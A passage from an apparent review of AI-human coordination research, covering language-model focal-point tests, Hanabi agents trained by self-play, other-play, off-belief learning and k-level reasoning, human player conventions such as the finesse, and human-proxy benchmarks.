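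A better test mixes human and machine answers, as Aharon and colleagues did with GPT-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. In Nottingham, under the "coordinate" instruction, the mixed group's normalised index was 0.87 below that of people alone. The cultural prompt narrowed this gap to 0.49. In Amsterdam, it narrowed the gap from 0.54 to 0.09. Telling the model who its partner was, or to think about their culture, therefore recovered much of the lost agreement in Amsterdam but less than half in Nottingham.

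The models did better when the focal point was geometric. In a game called the Bargaining Table, two players on a 9 × 9 board each decide, without talking, which of them should get each of several disks. If they agree, the chosen player gets the disk's value, and if they disagree, both lose a fifth of it. In pairings based on students' recorded choices, two people earned about 51 points between them over the set of games, while a person and a language model earned about 61. A fixed rule that gave each disk to the nearer player earned 66 or 76 with a human partner, depending on which side it played. A planner could easily propose this rule from the board alone, but the students' choices were needed to show that people would go along with it.

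Aharon and colleagues ran GPT-oss-120B and a smaller version of it at low, medium and high reasoning settings on the Amsterdam and Nottingham questions. More reasoning didn't clearly improve coordination, and sometimes made it worse. The larger model often wrote a long justification and then chose the first option in a shuffled list. Both models are weaker than some others in the study, such as GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro, so a stronger model might benefit more from the extra reasoning. But not every error came from missing knowledge or faulty calculation. With the cultural prompt and the highest reasoning setting, GPT-oss-120B often answered the question about years with 1978, because Nottingham Forest won the English football league that year, while most people in Nottingham were thinking of the millennium.

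## Hanabi agents trained without human games

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players can see everyone's cards except their own. *The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) proposed it as a test for AI because the rules allow so little communication that players have to infer each other's intentions from their moves. Several teams have since tried to train agents from the rules alone to do this with a stranger.

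### The rules and what a hint leaves out

In the two-player game, each player holds five cards facing the partner. The deck has 50 cards in five colours, and each colour has three 1s, two 2s, two 3s, two 4s and a single 5. The players share five piles, one per colour, and try to build each from 1 up to 5. Every card on a pile is worth a point, so a perfect score is 25. On each turn, a player does one of the following:

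- Give a hint, by naming a colour or a number and pointing out every card in the partner's hand that matches it. This uses up one of eight hint tokens.
- Discard a card and draw another, which recovers a token.
- Play a card, with or without knowing what it is. If it isn't the next one needed in its colour, the players lose the card and one of their three lives.

Finishing a pile also recovers a token. Losing all three lives ends the game with a score of 0 under the official rules, although some researchers let the players keep their points.

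Bard and colleagues calculate that a game allows at most 29 hints. The players want to play 25 cards, and fully identifying a card usually takes two hints, one for its colour and one for its number. Even though one hint can cover several cards, there aren't enough hints to identify them all, so good players learn to convey more information with each one.

Suppose all the piles are empty and Alice tells Bob that one of his cards is red. Three of the ten red cards are 1s, so if Bob can see no other red cards, his card has a 30% chance of being playable based on the literal hint alone. But Alice had little reason to use a hint token on a card he couldn't play, so it is probably a red 1. Bard and colleagues observe that even beginners make this inference in their first game.

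Experienced players also use a more advanced move called the finesse, which needs at least three people. Suppose the white pile is at 1 and the red pile is empty. Alice tells Carol that one of Carol's cards is a 2. It is the red 2, but Carol will assume it is the white 2 and try to play it. Bob, who plays before Carol, can foresee this mistake. The only sensible explanation for Alice's hint is that Bob holds the red 1 and should play it now. Bob can infer that he has the card by reasoning about Alice's intentions, but he also needs to know which of his cards it is. Players settle that with a rule, such as that it is the card he drew most recently.

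### One hint, two meanings

Agents trained by self-play also give their hints extra meanings, but often ones that no unfamiliar partner could guess. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu et al.) describes two agents from separate training runs. One named a particular colour to tell its partner to discard the first card, while the other took the same hint as an instruction to play the second card.

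Suppose the colour is yellow, the red pile stands at 1, the other piles are empty, and the agent receiving the hint holds this hand:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card | Red 1 | White 5 | Blue 3 | Green 2 | Yellow 4 |

The red pile already has a 1, so the agent giving the hint can see that the red 1 is useless and says "yellow". Under the rules, this means only that the fifth card is yellow and the others aren't. The partner it trained with would discard the red 1 and recover the token. The stranger plays the white 5, which loses a life and the only white 5 in the deck. Either code would have worked if both agents had used it.

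Hu and colleagues trained 12 agents with a strong self-play method called the Simplified Action Decoder. The agents averaged 23.97 points with copies of themselves and 2.52 with one another. An earlier agent from Bard's team showed the same pattern, scoring 22.7 with itself and 1.0 with separately trained partners, according to a survey of earlier results in *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2021).

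Players can also misread each other without any secret code. Hayler and colleagues had two language models, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT 5.2, play a small version of Hanabi with a single life. GPT 5.2 held a red 1 that it could play and a yellow 1 that was useless because the yellow pile already had one. An earlier hint had marked the yellow card as a 1. Gemini hinted "1" again, expecting GPT 5.2 to play the newly marked red card. GPT 5.2 assumed that its partner would mark only useful cards, so it concluded that both were playable. It played the one marked earlier, the yellow 1, and the pair lost the game. Both readings of the hint were sensible, but GPT 5.2 was relying on a rule that Gemini hadn't followed. Many human players use this rule, called the Good Touch principle, which says that a hint should mark only cards that will eventually go on a pile.

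### Shuffling the colours

Other-play prevents codes like "yellow means discard" by randomly shuffling the labels of Hanabi's five colours. A card that one agent sees as yellow may look blue to the other, so neither can learn a special meaning for yellow. The numbers can't be shuffled because their order matters.

Other-play raised cross-play scores from 2.52 to 15.32, while self-play scores hardly changed. Hu and colleagues also gave the self-play agents an extra training task, predicting whether each of their cards was playable, safe to discard or unknown. This raised cross-play scores slightly more, to 17.65, without any shuffling. They think the task encouraged agents to act on what the rules had revealed. Combining it with other-play raised the score to 22.07. So symmetry explains only part of the failure, and a task designed specifically for Hanabi fixed much of the rest.

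Shuffling the colours doesn't eliminate every code. One agent used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", and renaming the colours leaves that rule unchanged. Most of the 12 other-play agents named a card's number to say that it was playable, but one named its colour instead. Other-play can't prevent this difference because colours and numbers aren't interchangeable.

Hu and colleagues also recruited 20 members of a board game club, who knew Hanabi but weren't experts. Each played one game with the other-play agent and one with a strong self-play agent. To make the comparison fairer, two people played each deck, one with each agent.

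| Partner | Average score with people | Games in which the pair lost all their lives |
|---|---|---|
| Other-play agent | 15.75 | 45% |
| Self-play agent | 9.15 | 85% |

The other-play agent did better on 15 of the 20 decks and tied on two. Hu and colleagues let players keep their points after losing all their lives. Under the official rules, the other-play average could not have exceeded 13.75, because 45% of the games would have scored 0.

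The self-play agent in this test had averaged 20.99 in cross-play with agents that differed from it only in their random starting point. By that measure it could already play well with unfamiliar partners, but it played badly with people.

### Off-belief learning

Self-play codes depend on a circle. One agent says "yellow" to mean "discard" because its partner reads it that way, and the partner reads it that way because that is how the agent uses it. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Belief Learning*, broke the circle by fixing in advance how agents interpret past moves. Their method has four steps:

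1. Choose a base policy, π₀. Usually this is to make legal moves at random.
2. Train a belief model. It takes everything a player has seen and estimates what cards that player might hold, on the assumption that π₀ chose every past move.
3. Train a new policy, π₁. On each of its turns, draw a possible hand from the belief model and put it in place of the player's real hand in a separate simulation. Make the chosen move there, let the partner respond using π₁, and work out how good the result is.
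4. Adjust π₁ towards the moves that do best in these simulations, and repeat.

If h is what a player has seen so far, the method values the player's position as

V(h) = E_s [ V_π₁(s) ], with s drawn from B_π₀(h)

B_π₀(h) is the belief from step 2, a probability for each full game state s, including the hidden cards. V_π₁(s) is the average score if everyone plays π₁ from s onwards. The agent therefore treats past moves as though they came from π₀, but expects competent play from now on. The method gets its name from this deliberately false belief about the past.

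Drawing a new hand in step 3 prevents secret codes from forming. If training continued from the real hand, an agent could learn that its first card was usually junk whenever its partner said "yellow", and a code would start to form. In the simulated hands, the first card is junk only as often as the cards and the literal hints imply, so the agent has no such pattern to learn.

A random π₀ produces grounded play, in which the agent infers from its partner's past actions only what the rules guarantee they reveal. A random player would be just as likely to say "red" whether or not the red card was playable, so Bob's estimate stays at 30%. He still has a reason to give hints, because he expects his partner to use the facts well.

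This expectation separates off-belief learning from training an agent to do its best with a partner that acts at random and would ignore any hint. Hu and colleagues compared the two in a version of the Cat and Dog game. Agents trained for a random partner ended the game for 1 point. Off-belief agents gave up points to remove the wall, which let Bob see the animal, and scored 5. Self-play agents used the light and scored 10 or −10, depending on whether the two partners' codes happened to match.

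Hu and colleagues also prove that the method has only one solution, by working backwards from the end of the game. At the last move, π₀ determines what the player believes, and therefore how good each action is. Once the last move is settled, the same is true of the one before it, and so on back to the start. The agent chooses equally good moves equally often, so ties don't lead different runs to different policies. Two teams that start from the same π₀ and settings should therefore arrive at the same policy without exchanging anything else.

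The proof covers only games in which players take turns. If two players choose simultaneously between two identical buttons, there are no earlier moves to reinterpret, so off-belief learning is the same as self-play and may settle on either button. Hu and colleagues suggest treating one player as moving first, unseen by the other. The second player then assumes the first pressed at random and has no reason to prefer either button. Both end up choosing at random and match half the time.

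### What the higher levels add

Grounded play doesn't account for the fact that partners usually give hints for a reason. To include this, Hu and colleagues repeated the procedure with the level 1 policy as the new π₀. A level 2 agent interprets past moves as though a level 1 agent had made them, a level 3 agent as though a level 2 agent had, and so on.

Return to Bob's red card. Suppose a level 1 partner is six times as likely to say "red" when the card is playable as when it isn't, because the fact is more useful then. Bob's estimate at level 2 becomes

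(0.3 × 6) / (0.3 × 6 + 0.7 × 1) = 0.72

A level 2 agent may now play a card that a level 1 agent would have kept. A level 3 agent expects its partner to take this into account and avoid saying "red" when the card would fail, so the hint becomes even stronger. The figure of six is invented, but Hu and colleagues describe the same process in their agents. Level 1 agents name the colour or the number first, depending on which is more likely to leave the partner with a playable card. Level 2 agents infer information from that order, and higher levels strengthen it into conventions.

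A level 2 agent also learns from the moves its partner passes up. If one of those moves looked good, the agent infers that its partner can see something wrong with it.

In Hanabi, level 1 averaged 20.92 points when playing with itself and 20.85 with separately trained copies. It knew both the colour and number of more than 60% of the cards it played. Most of the others were safe to play based on their number alone, such as any 1 early in the game. Level 1 used up its hints quickly, so late in the game it sometimes gambled on unknown cards while it still had lives to spare. Level 4 averaged 23.76 points with separately trained copies.

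Hu and colleagues then paired their agents with Clone Bot, a human proxy they trained to imitate recorded human games. Level 1 scored 13.56 and other-play scored 8.55, so a policy with no conventions did better with the proxy than one with well-developed conventions of its own. Level 2 added about two and a half points, but levels 3 and 4 together added less than one, bringing the score to 16.76. Clone Bot scored 21.01 when paired with itself.

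### Reasoning about a partner one level down

In K-level reasoning, a simpler version of cognitive hierarchy theory, level 1 learns the best reply to a random player, level 2 learns the best reply to level 1, and so on. Unlike off-belief learning, it assumes that the partner's future moves, like the past ones, come from the level below.

In Hanabi, a level 1 agent learns to use the facts in a random player's hints but has no reason to give hints itself, since its partner won't act on them. A level 2 agent has a partner that does use the facts in hints, so it learns to give them. A level 3 agent can then learn that its partner gives hints for a purpose.

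The other-play team had tried k-level reasoning and given up because their level 5 agents averaged only 2.04 in cross-play. Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022) got it to work in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* by changing the training schedule. Training each level for 24 hours and freezing it before starting the next gave a cross-play score of 17.17. Training all the levels together, with each periodically receiving the latest version of the one below, raised the score to 22.14.

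A frozen partner has fixed quirks, and the next level learns to exploit them. When the levels were trained one at a time, level 5 lost all its lives in 0.4% of games with the level 4 agent it had trained with, but in about 20% of games with level 4 agents from other runs. When all the levels train together, the partner starts out almost random and keeps changing, so its quirks are less reliable and the learner has to depend more on literal information. Training them together reduced the rate with level 4 agents from other runs to 0.6%.

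Cui and colleagues also trained a final agent to respond well to the whole hierarchy, with more weight on the top two levels. The table compares the methods, using scores from their paper and from *Off-Belief Learning*.

| Method | With itself | With separately trained copies | With Clone Bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 | 0.83 |
| Other-play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
| Off-belief, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
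| Off-belief, level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 16.03 |
| Off-belief, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |
| K-level, one level at a time | 16.97 | 17.17 | 13.03 |
| K-level, all levels together | 22.29 | 22.14 | 15.86 |
| K-level with final agent | 23.40 | 23.29 | 16.59 |

Cui and colleagues claimed that their method got the best result with Clone Bot, but they listed the score for level 4 off-belief learning as 16.00, while the off-belief learning paper reports 16.76. The two methods are probably about equally good with this partner.

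In theory, a k-level hierarchy depends only on the random player it starts from, so every run should give the same result. In practice, agents built this way scored 2, 17 or 22 depending on how the researchers trained them. A low score for one of these methods is therefore weak evidence that reasoning from the rules can't do better.

### What human partners thought

Unlike people, Clone Bot can't work out what a strange hint meant or adapt to an odd partner. Siu and colleagues tested the other-play agent with 29 adults, who played three games with it and three with SmartBot, a program with handwritten rules. The participants didn't know which partner was which, and the order varied.

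Siu and colleagues expected the other-play agent to score higher and be better liked. They found no significant difference in score, although with so few participants they could have missed a modest one. The participants clearly preferred SmartBot, which they trusted more, understood better and thought the better player. The 19 who rated themselves as experienced were much harsher on the other-play agent than the ten novices were. One participant scored 70 points over three games with the other-play agent and 35 with SmartBot, and still strongly preferred SmartBot. Another complained about the other-play agent's response to hints: "I gave him information and he just throws it away."

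*In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025) explains that SmartBot uses common human conventions. Its author therefore gave it knowledge of people that the other-play agent lacked. This knowledge didn't measurably raise the score, but it made SmartBot's moves intelligible. An agent can apparently do fairly well with people by being robust to how they play, while they do much of the adapting.

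The 2025 study was larger, with 241 people, and their partners included off-belief agents at levels 1, 2 and 4. The team's score only weakly predicted how much people liked an agent, while self-play and cross-play scores were weak to moderate predictors. Siu and colleagues also found evidence that people dislike moves that look irrational, even if the agent has a reason for them.

These agents' scores are hard to compare with a human partner's. *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021) gives an average of 17 for pairs of people on Hanab.live. That isn't far above other-play's 15.75, but the players and conditions differed. Two earlier hand-written programs averaged about 15 with people, in experiments with hundreds of participants. Their programmers started from the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims of conversation, such as being relevant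 and saying no more than necessary. Programs that drew on a general account of how people communicate thus did about as well as a policy learned from the game alone.

Newer work often uses human data to build the AI partner or the test. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) reports a study in which 94 people played with another person and two programs. One program's rules came from human play, and the other learned Hanabi by playing with the first. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) tests methods, including zero-shot ones, with simulated human players built from more than 100,000 human games.

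### Which policy, and who agreed to it

The methods did derive two things that people use, grounded play and the assumption that a partner usually gives a hint because it will help. Both follow from the rules and have a functional reason, so neither is strictly a convention. They account for most of the score in the off-belief experiments, where level 1, paired with a separately trained copy, scored only about three points below level 4.

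The rest depended on the method. Hu and colleagues tested their agents with one bot that hinted mainly by number and another that hinted mainly by colour:

| Agent | With the number bot | With the colour bot |
|---|---|---|
| Other-play | 22.81 | 4.05 |
| Off-belief, level 1 | 10.83 | 13.21 |
| Off-belief, level 2 | 15.99 | 18.74 |
| Off-belief, level 4 | 14.46 | 21.78 |

The number bot was an other-play agent, which explains the high score in the first row. With off-belief learning, extra levels made the agent better with the colour bot but, after level 2, slightly worse with the number bot. Both methods start from the rules of the same game without human data, yet they lead to different habits. Clone Bot hints by colour or number depending on the situation. The level 4 agent was similar to Clone Bot in how much it knew about the cards it played, but the score of 16.76 suggests that many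 of their signals still differed.

More reasoning didn't reliably bring agents closer to people either. In three-player Hanabi, off-belief agents kept improving with separately trained copies, from 20.41 at level 1 to 23.02 at level 4. With Clone Bot, they peaked at 14.09 at level 2 and then slipped to 13.88. In Siu and colleagues' two-player tests with a mixed pool of other programs, level 4 averaged 13.5 and level 2 averaged 14.8. Agents at higher levels are better at interpreting partners who reason the same way, which helps only if the actual partner does too.

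The agents in cross-play also rely on more prior agreement than it seems, none of which the players at the board game club had. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* addresses which learning rule independent designers should agree on if they can't coordinate beforehand. That is a sensible engineering question, but an agreed learning rule is itself a shared arrangement, like the tie-breaking formula that repairs other-play. For off-belief learning, the designers must agree on π₀, the number of levels and how to treat near-ties. For k-level reasoning, even the training timetable matters.

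Some of these choices are less arbitrary than the meaning of "yellow". Any base policy that ignores the players' hidden cards leads to the same level 1, so designers who had never met might well choose a random policy. The number of levels is harder to justify. People usually reason only a few steps ahead about each other, and fewer when they expect an inexperienced partner. An agent would need evidence about its partners to know how many levels to use.

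Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their method also fails to capture how people discard. Human players try to make their discards as predictable as possible, so that a partner who is unsure what they know can still tell which card they will discard next. A planner could infer that predictability is useful, but the partner also has to know which card to expect.

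## Hanabi as experienced people play it

Experienced players agree beforehand which card to discard next instead of leaving the choice to inference. The H-Group, a community that started in February 2016 and plays on the website Hanab Live, has published its discard rule along with many others. Its members settle their conventions before a game begins and keep an official record of them, according to H-Group's *About*. Newcomers spend about an hour on the basics. H-Group's *The Beginner's Guide* compares playing without the basics to people trying to find each other in a dark room "with their arms flailing". Aspiring experts can then expect many practice games and "countless mistakes", according to H-Group's *learning path*.

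### Which card to discard

An H-Group player with no better move discards the oldest card that no hint has touched, which the group calls the chop. New cards enter the hand on the left, so the chop is usually on the right.

Suppose a two-player game has just begun with these hands:

| Slot | 1 (newest) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (oldest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | Blue 5 | Red 4 | Green 3 | Green 3 | Blue 2 |
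| Bob | Blue 1 | Red 3 | Yellow 2 | Green 4 | Yellow 2 |

Alice's chop is the blue 2. If Bob wants her to keep it, he can hint "2", and her chop moves to the green 3 in slot 4. Discarding that card is safe because she also holds the other green 3.

The deal comes from *Intro to Referential Sieve*, a guide to a rival system that a player called timotree invented in 2021. In Referential Sieve the chop is the newest card, so Alice is about to discard the only blue 5 in the deck. Bob can prevent this by hinting "4". The hint touches her red 4, and in this system a number hint means "discard the card to the right of the one I touched". Alice discards a green 3 and keeps the blue 5, even though Bob didn't hint it.

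Either system works if both players use it. If Bob follows H-Group and Alice follows Referential Sieve, Bob sees no threat to the blue 5 and uses his turn for something else. Alice then discards the 5, and the blue pile can never get past 4.

The game does give players a reason to have some default discard. Hint tokens are scarce, and a player who knows which card will go next can save them for the cards in danger. There is also a reason to choose the oldest card. Board Game Arena's *Tips hanabi* argues that a card which has stayed in the hand for a long time without a hint is probably useless. Suppose half of all old cards matter, and a partner would by now have hinted four in five of those. The chance that an unhinted old card matters is then

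(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1) = 1/6

The figures are invented, but the inference is sound and needs no data about a particular partner. It doesn't help on the first turn, when all the cards are equally old. It is also partly circular, because partners are especially careful to hint the oldest cards if they expect those cards to be discarded next.

There is also a reason to choose the newest card. The player sodiumdebt, who compares the two systems in *2p review*, notes that once the useful 1s are on the piles, a freshly drawn card is much more likely to be useless than an old one. The deck contains fifteen 1s, and only five of them can score. Sodiumdebt credits each system with advantages from its choice of chop, and doubts that anyone can prove objectively which conventions are strong. A planner could therefore work out that a default is useful and find good arguments for two candidates,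 but it would still have to learn which one its partner uses.

### A hint that makes someone play a different card

The finesse depends on a longer chain of reasoning. H-Group's *The Finesse* gives a three-player example in which the red pile is at 2, Cathy holds the red 4, and nobody has hinted any of Bob's cards.

1. Alice hints "red" to Cathy, touching the red 4.
2. Bob sees that the red 4 isn't playable yet. If Alice hasn't made a mistake, someone must have the red 3.
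3. Bob sees no hinted red 3 in anyone else's hand, so he concludes that he has it.
4. He checks whether any of his own hinted cards could be the red 3. If one could, he would play that, which H-Group calls a prompt. He has none.
5. He plays his leftmost unhinted card without knowing anything about it. It is the red 3.
6. Cathy sees him do this, realises that her card must be the red 4, and plays it.

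Alice has used one token to get two cards played, and neither player ever received a full description of a card.

Much of this follows from the goal if the players trust one another to act sensibly. Checking hinted cards first is reasonable, because a card that a player knows is red is more likely to be the red 3 than one he knows nothing about. He should play at once, since Cathy may otherwise think she has the red 3 and play her card too early.

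But at step 5, Bob has five unhinted cards and no literal information that favours the leftmost. If he chose at random, he would find the red 3 one time in five. One weak reason to choose the newest card is that his partners have had the least time to hint it directly. Still, the second card from the left would work almost as well if everyone used it. Step 1 also relies on a convention, because Bob has to know that Alice's hint means "play this card" rather than "keep this card".

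Once players have learned a few such rules, they can work out others. H-Group's *Summary / Cheat Sheet* lists an elaborate kind of prompt and five elaborate finesses as special cases of one principle: play any matching hinted cards from left to right, then unhinted cards from left to right, until the promised card appears. If Bob's leftmost card turned out to be a playable yellow 1, he would know to play the next card on his following turn. A good planner could probably derive all six from the principle.

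Less organised groups use parts of the same system. Chen (2023), in *the depth of hanabi*, remembers playing at a summer math camp with little strategy but "some form of a Finesse-type blind play". The campers also took a hint to mean "play all" the cards it touched, whereas H-Group focuses each hint on one card. Players on the website Board Game Arena use finesses but not H-Group's rule that a colour hint touching the chop is about that card. In the forum thread *can there be a way for beginners to learn how to play*, a player called dmpr0 advises a newcomer to study H-Group's guide anyway and let other players correct the differences.

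Referential Sieve also uses a hint about one card to get a different card played, but its rule is simpler. A colour hint means "play the card to the left of the one I touched". In the two-player deal above, Alice would hint "red" to make Bob play his blue 1. An H-Group player in Bob's seat would mistake the hinted card, a red 3, for a red 1, play it and lose a life. So people who know Hanabi well can misread each other as badly as the self-play agents that disagreed about "yellow".

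### The convention gap

Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026), in *The Convention Gap*, measure how much better people do than the literal content of their hints would allow. Before each play, a program counts every hand that fits the hints and the visible cards, and calculates the probability that the chosen card will fail. For N plays, the convention gap is

gap = (1/N) Σᵢ pᵢ − (1/N) Σᵢ yᵢ

Here pᵢ is the calculated probability that play i fails, and yᵢ is 1 if it fails and 0 if it doesn't. The gap is the predicted failure rate minus the actual rate, in percentage points.

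In their worked example, hints have established that a card is red or blue and that it isn't a 1. The red pile is at 1 and the blue pile at 3. The player can also see one copy each of the red 2, red 3, red 4 and blue 3 in the partner's hand or the discard pile. The other cards in the player's hand arrived after the hints, so they add no information. These possibilities remain:

| Card | Copies not yet seen | Playable now? |
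|---|---|---|
| Red 2 | 1 | Yes |
| Red 3 | 1 | No |
| Red 4 | 1 | No |
| Red 5 | 1 | No |
| Blue 2 | 1 | No |
| Blue 3 | 0 | No |
| Blue 4 | 2 | Yes |
| Blue 5 | 1 | No |

Five of the eight unseen copies would fail, so p = 5/8. If players in this position failed only one time in eight, the gap would be 50 percentage points.

Fukushima and colleagues applied the measure to 9,017 plays by 155 people in 425 two-player games from Hanab Live, and to five levels of off-belief agents.

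| Players | Predicted failures | Actual failures | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human pairs | 31.4% | 5.3% | +26.2 |
| Off-belief, level 1 | 7.8% | 6.3% | +1.6 |
| Off-belief, level 2 | 15.4% | 3.0% | +12.4 |
| Off-belief, level 3 | 19.1% | 2.2% | +16.9 |
| Off-belief, level 4 | 22.3% | 2.5% | +19.9 |
| Off-belief, level 5 | 24.1% | 2.4% | +21.7 |

On the same turns, the card with the lowest calculated risk would have failed 15.6% of the time, about three times as often as the card people played, so they weren't just choosing the cards that looked safest.

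Fukushima and colleagues prove that the gap approaches zero over many games if three conditions hold: the shuffle is fair, the player uses only what the game has shown, and the partner's choices reveal nothing beyond their literal content. A positive gap in fair games therefore shows that the partner's choices carried extra information, unless the players had another source, such as chat. It doesn't show that the players shared an arbitrary code. In one simulation, a partner who hinted playable cards and a player who played whatever the partner hinted produced a gap of 15.5 points. Two good planners could adopt both habits without knowing H-Group's conventions.

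Games between people and programs help separate these explanations. Fukushima and colleagues analysed older records of 228 people playing with three hand-written programs, two of which chose their hints by reasoning about what the person would do. People failed 24.2% of the time when they played a card that one hint had touched, against a predicted 48.9%. They failed 84.3% of the time when they played a card that no hint had touched, which was worse than the predicted 72.2%. Human pairs on Hanab Live failed on 22.3% of the untouched cards they played, against a predicted 68.5%. The two groups differed in experience as well as partners, so the comparison is rough. But it fits the finesse example, in which a player can infer part of a hint's meaning by assuming it has a purpose and needs an agreed slot to infer the rest.

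Two pairs can also have equal gaps but attach different meanings to their clues. A pair using H-Group and a pair using Referential Sieve could have exactly the same gap and still play badly if they swapped partners.

### Where people and off-belief agents differ

In a follow-up, Fukushima and Puphal broke the gap down by situation. Three-quarters of level 5's gap comes from cards it plays right after its partner names the cards' colour. Level 5 often doesn't know the number, and on literal information these plays should fail 41.1% of the time, but they fail only 0.8% of the time. Level 5 evidently treats a colour hint as an instruction to play. People do much the same, with a gap of 40.9 points in this situation compared with level 5's 40.3.

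The agents learned this rule without human data, but the game doesn't require it, since most of the other-play agents used number hints for the same purpose. Even the level 5 agent can manage with a variant. When Fukushima and Puphal stopped it from playing a card straight after a colour hint, it made many of the blocked plays a turn later and they succeeded just as often, though its average score fell from 24.10 to 22.07.

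To compare people with agents at each level of reasoning, Fukushima and Puphal set aside 11 of 21 situations in which the human gap was larger than every agent's. In the other ten, human and agent gaps differed by an average of 15.9 points at level 1 and 4.1 at level 2. The difference was 2.4 points smaller at level 5 than at level 2, but that improvement could be chance. The gaps in these ten situations were bound to look fairly similar, because the situations where the human gap most exceeded the agents' had been removed, and some of the ten involve fully identified cards, for which everyone's gap is zero. The comparison is better evidence that, once an agent assumes hints have a purpose, more levels bring it little closer to people, even on the conventions they share.

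The human surplus is largest when a hint touches one card and the player immediately plays another, which Fukushima and Puphal call indirect reference. After colour hints of this kind, the gap was 61.3 points for humans and 13.7 for level 5. In 193 of these human plays, no hint had ever touched the played card. The predicted failure rate for those plays was 69.6%, but only 5.7% failed.

Fukushima and Puphal think this pattern matches the finesse. With only two players, both cards have to be in the same hand. Suppose Bob already knows that one of his cards is a 4, the red pile is at 2, and Alice hints "red", touching only that card. If she means him to play it, he must also have the red 3, so he plays his leftmost unhinted card first. Some of the 193 plays could instead come from people using Referential Sieve, whose colour rule also has players play a card that the hint didn't touch. But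 that system can't explain the whole surplus if *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* is right that all the games in its collection follow H-Group conventions, because the gap for indirect colour hints was 48.9 points in that collection's two-player games.

Off-belief training may be unable to produce a convention of hinting one card to get another played. Each level interprets hints as if they came from the level below, so if that level never hints this way, the next has no reason to interpret a hint that way. Level 5 also scores very well without the convention, averaging 24.16 points when paired with itself, compared with 18.52 in the human games. An agent can be a stronger player than its human partner and still have had no reason to develop a signal the partner expects.

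The people in these games had a published system to learn from, so their results don't describe casual players. But they didn't need much practice with each other. The gap was 22.1 points for pairs who appeared together only once and whose members hardly appeared otherwise, and 26.6 for pairs with at least five games together. The records don't show how much they had played elsewhere, but the small difference suggests that they relied mostly on what they had learned from the community rather than from a particular partner.

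### What records of human games add

*Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* tests how well agents play with human proxies, and how much human data helps. Its organisers built the two-player proxies from 101,096 games on Hanab Live. They first trained a network to predict each player's next move, which gave them a clone of human play. The clones were fragile, and two copies playing together scored zero in 11% or 18% of games, depending on the version. The organisers then let the clones improve through self-play, with a penalty for drifting away from human habits:

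loss = (1 − λ) × L + λ × D

L is the usual self-play loss, which falls as the agent plays better. D measures how far the agent's move probabilities differ from the clone's, and λ, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the penalty. The resulting proxies scored zero in at most 0.1% of games with copies of themselves and averaged about 22.8 points. They still predicted the exact human move 63% of the time, slightly less often than the clones.

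Training started from the human clone, but without the penalty it produced agents that were weak, incompatible with people, or both. Planning for a higher score can therefore destroy conventions that an agent already has, because two copies of the agent can replace them together without lowering their score.

Hu and colleagues' 2022 work on human-regularised search in Hanabi is based on the same idea. Search means examining the likely results of several moves before choosing one, and regularisation keeps the choice close to what a person might do. The challenge's organisers cite this work, along with research on the board game Diplomacy, as evidence that regularised methods make agents stronger while keeping them compatible with the conventions of the people they imitate.

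The organisers kept the proxies and most of the data private. They released 1,858 two-player games to encourage methods that need little human data. They scored each agent over 1,000 games with the proxies and measured how well it predicted moves in unseen human games. The prediction error in the last column is the average of −log q, where q is the probability the agent gave to the move the person made.

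| Method | Human games used | Average score | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-belief, level 4 | None | 21.04 | 1.33 |
| Other-play | None | 13.91 | 7.81 |
| Self-play | None | 10.16 | 12.60 |
| Best response to a clone | 1,858 | 19.41 | 10.82 |
| Clone improved with a penalty | 1,858 | 12.76 | 0.96 |
| Clone alone | 1,858 | 2.12 | 0.86 |
| Best response to a clone | About 100,000 | 22.59 | 5.00 |

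The best response was an agent trained to score well with a clone as its partner. With the full dataset it nearly equalled the proxies' average of 22.76, but with the small one it did worse than level 4 off-belief learning, which used no human games. Of the small-data methods, the clone alone was the best at predicting what people would do, yet it scored lowest when playing with them. Knowing what people usually do in familiar positions wasn't enough once the game moved beyond them.

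The organisers had no off-belief agent to test in the three-player version. Other-play scored 12.87 without human data, and the penalised clone scored 14.03 after training on 1,221 released games. The proxies averaged 20.86 when they played with each other.

If the proxies play like people, the off-belief result means that human records add only about a point and a half to the score in the two-player game, and that these methods need far more than 1,858 games to achieve that gain. But level 4 had scored only 16.76 with Clone Bot, an earlier proxy, so the result depends heavily on which proxy is used. The newer proxies may be better at recovering when their partner does something unexpected. The organisers say that the final test of their proxies would be games with people.

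A proxy can also copy common conventions and miss rare ones. Fukushima and Puphal trained a plain clone on 1,700 of the released games, and it learned to play cards after colour hints. But when it played an unhinted card it had just drawn, it failed 95.5% of the time. Its gap for indirect colour hints was about −6 points, compared with +61 for people. They attribute this to a shortage of examples, since only about one in a hundred plays is of this kind.

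The clone's partner in this test was level 5, which almost never gives indirect hints. A clone that had learned the finesse perfectly would also have failed whenever it mistook one of level 5's ordinary hints for a finesse. Fukushima and Puphal checked that a clone of level 5 could play with the same partner, but that clone shared the partner's conventions. They did not test the challenge's own proxies, which had about sixty times as much data and further training. Those proxies may well have learned the finesse, but their high scores with level 4 don't establish it.

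## Cooking together in Overcooked

Hanabi players need conventions largely because they can't see their own cards. In the video game Overcooked, by contrast, two cooks share a kitchen and both can see everything in it. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, built a simplified version of the game to test whether agents trained without people could cooperate with them.

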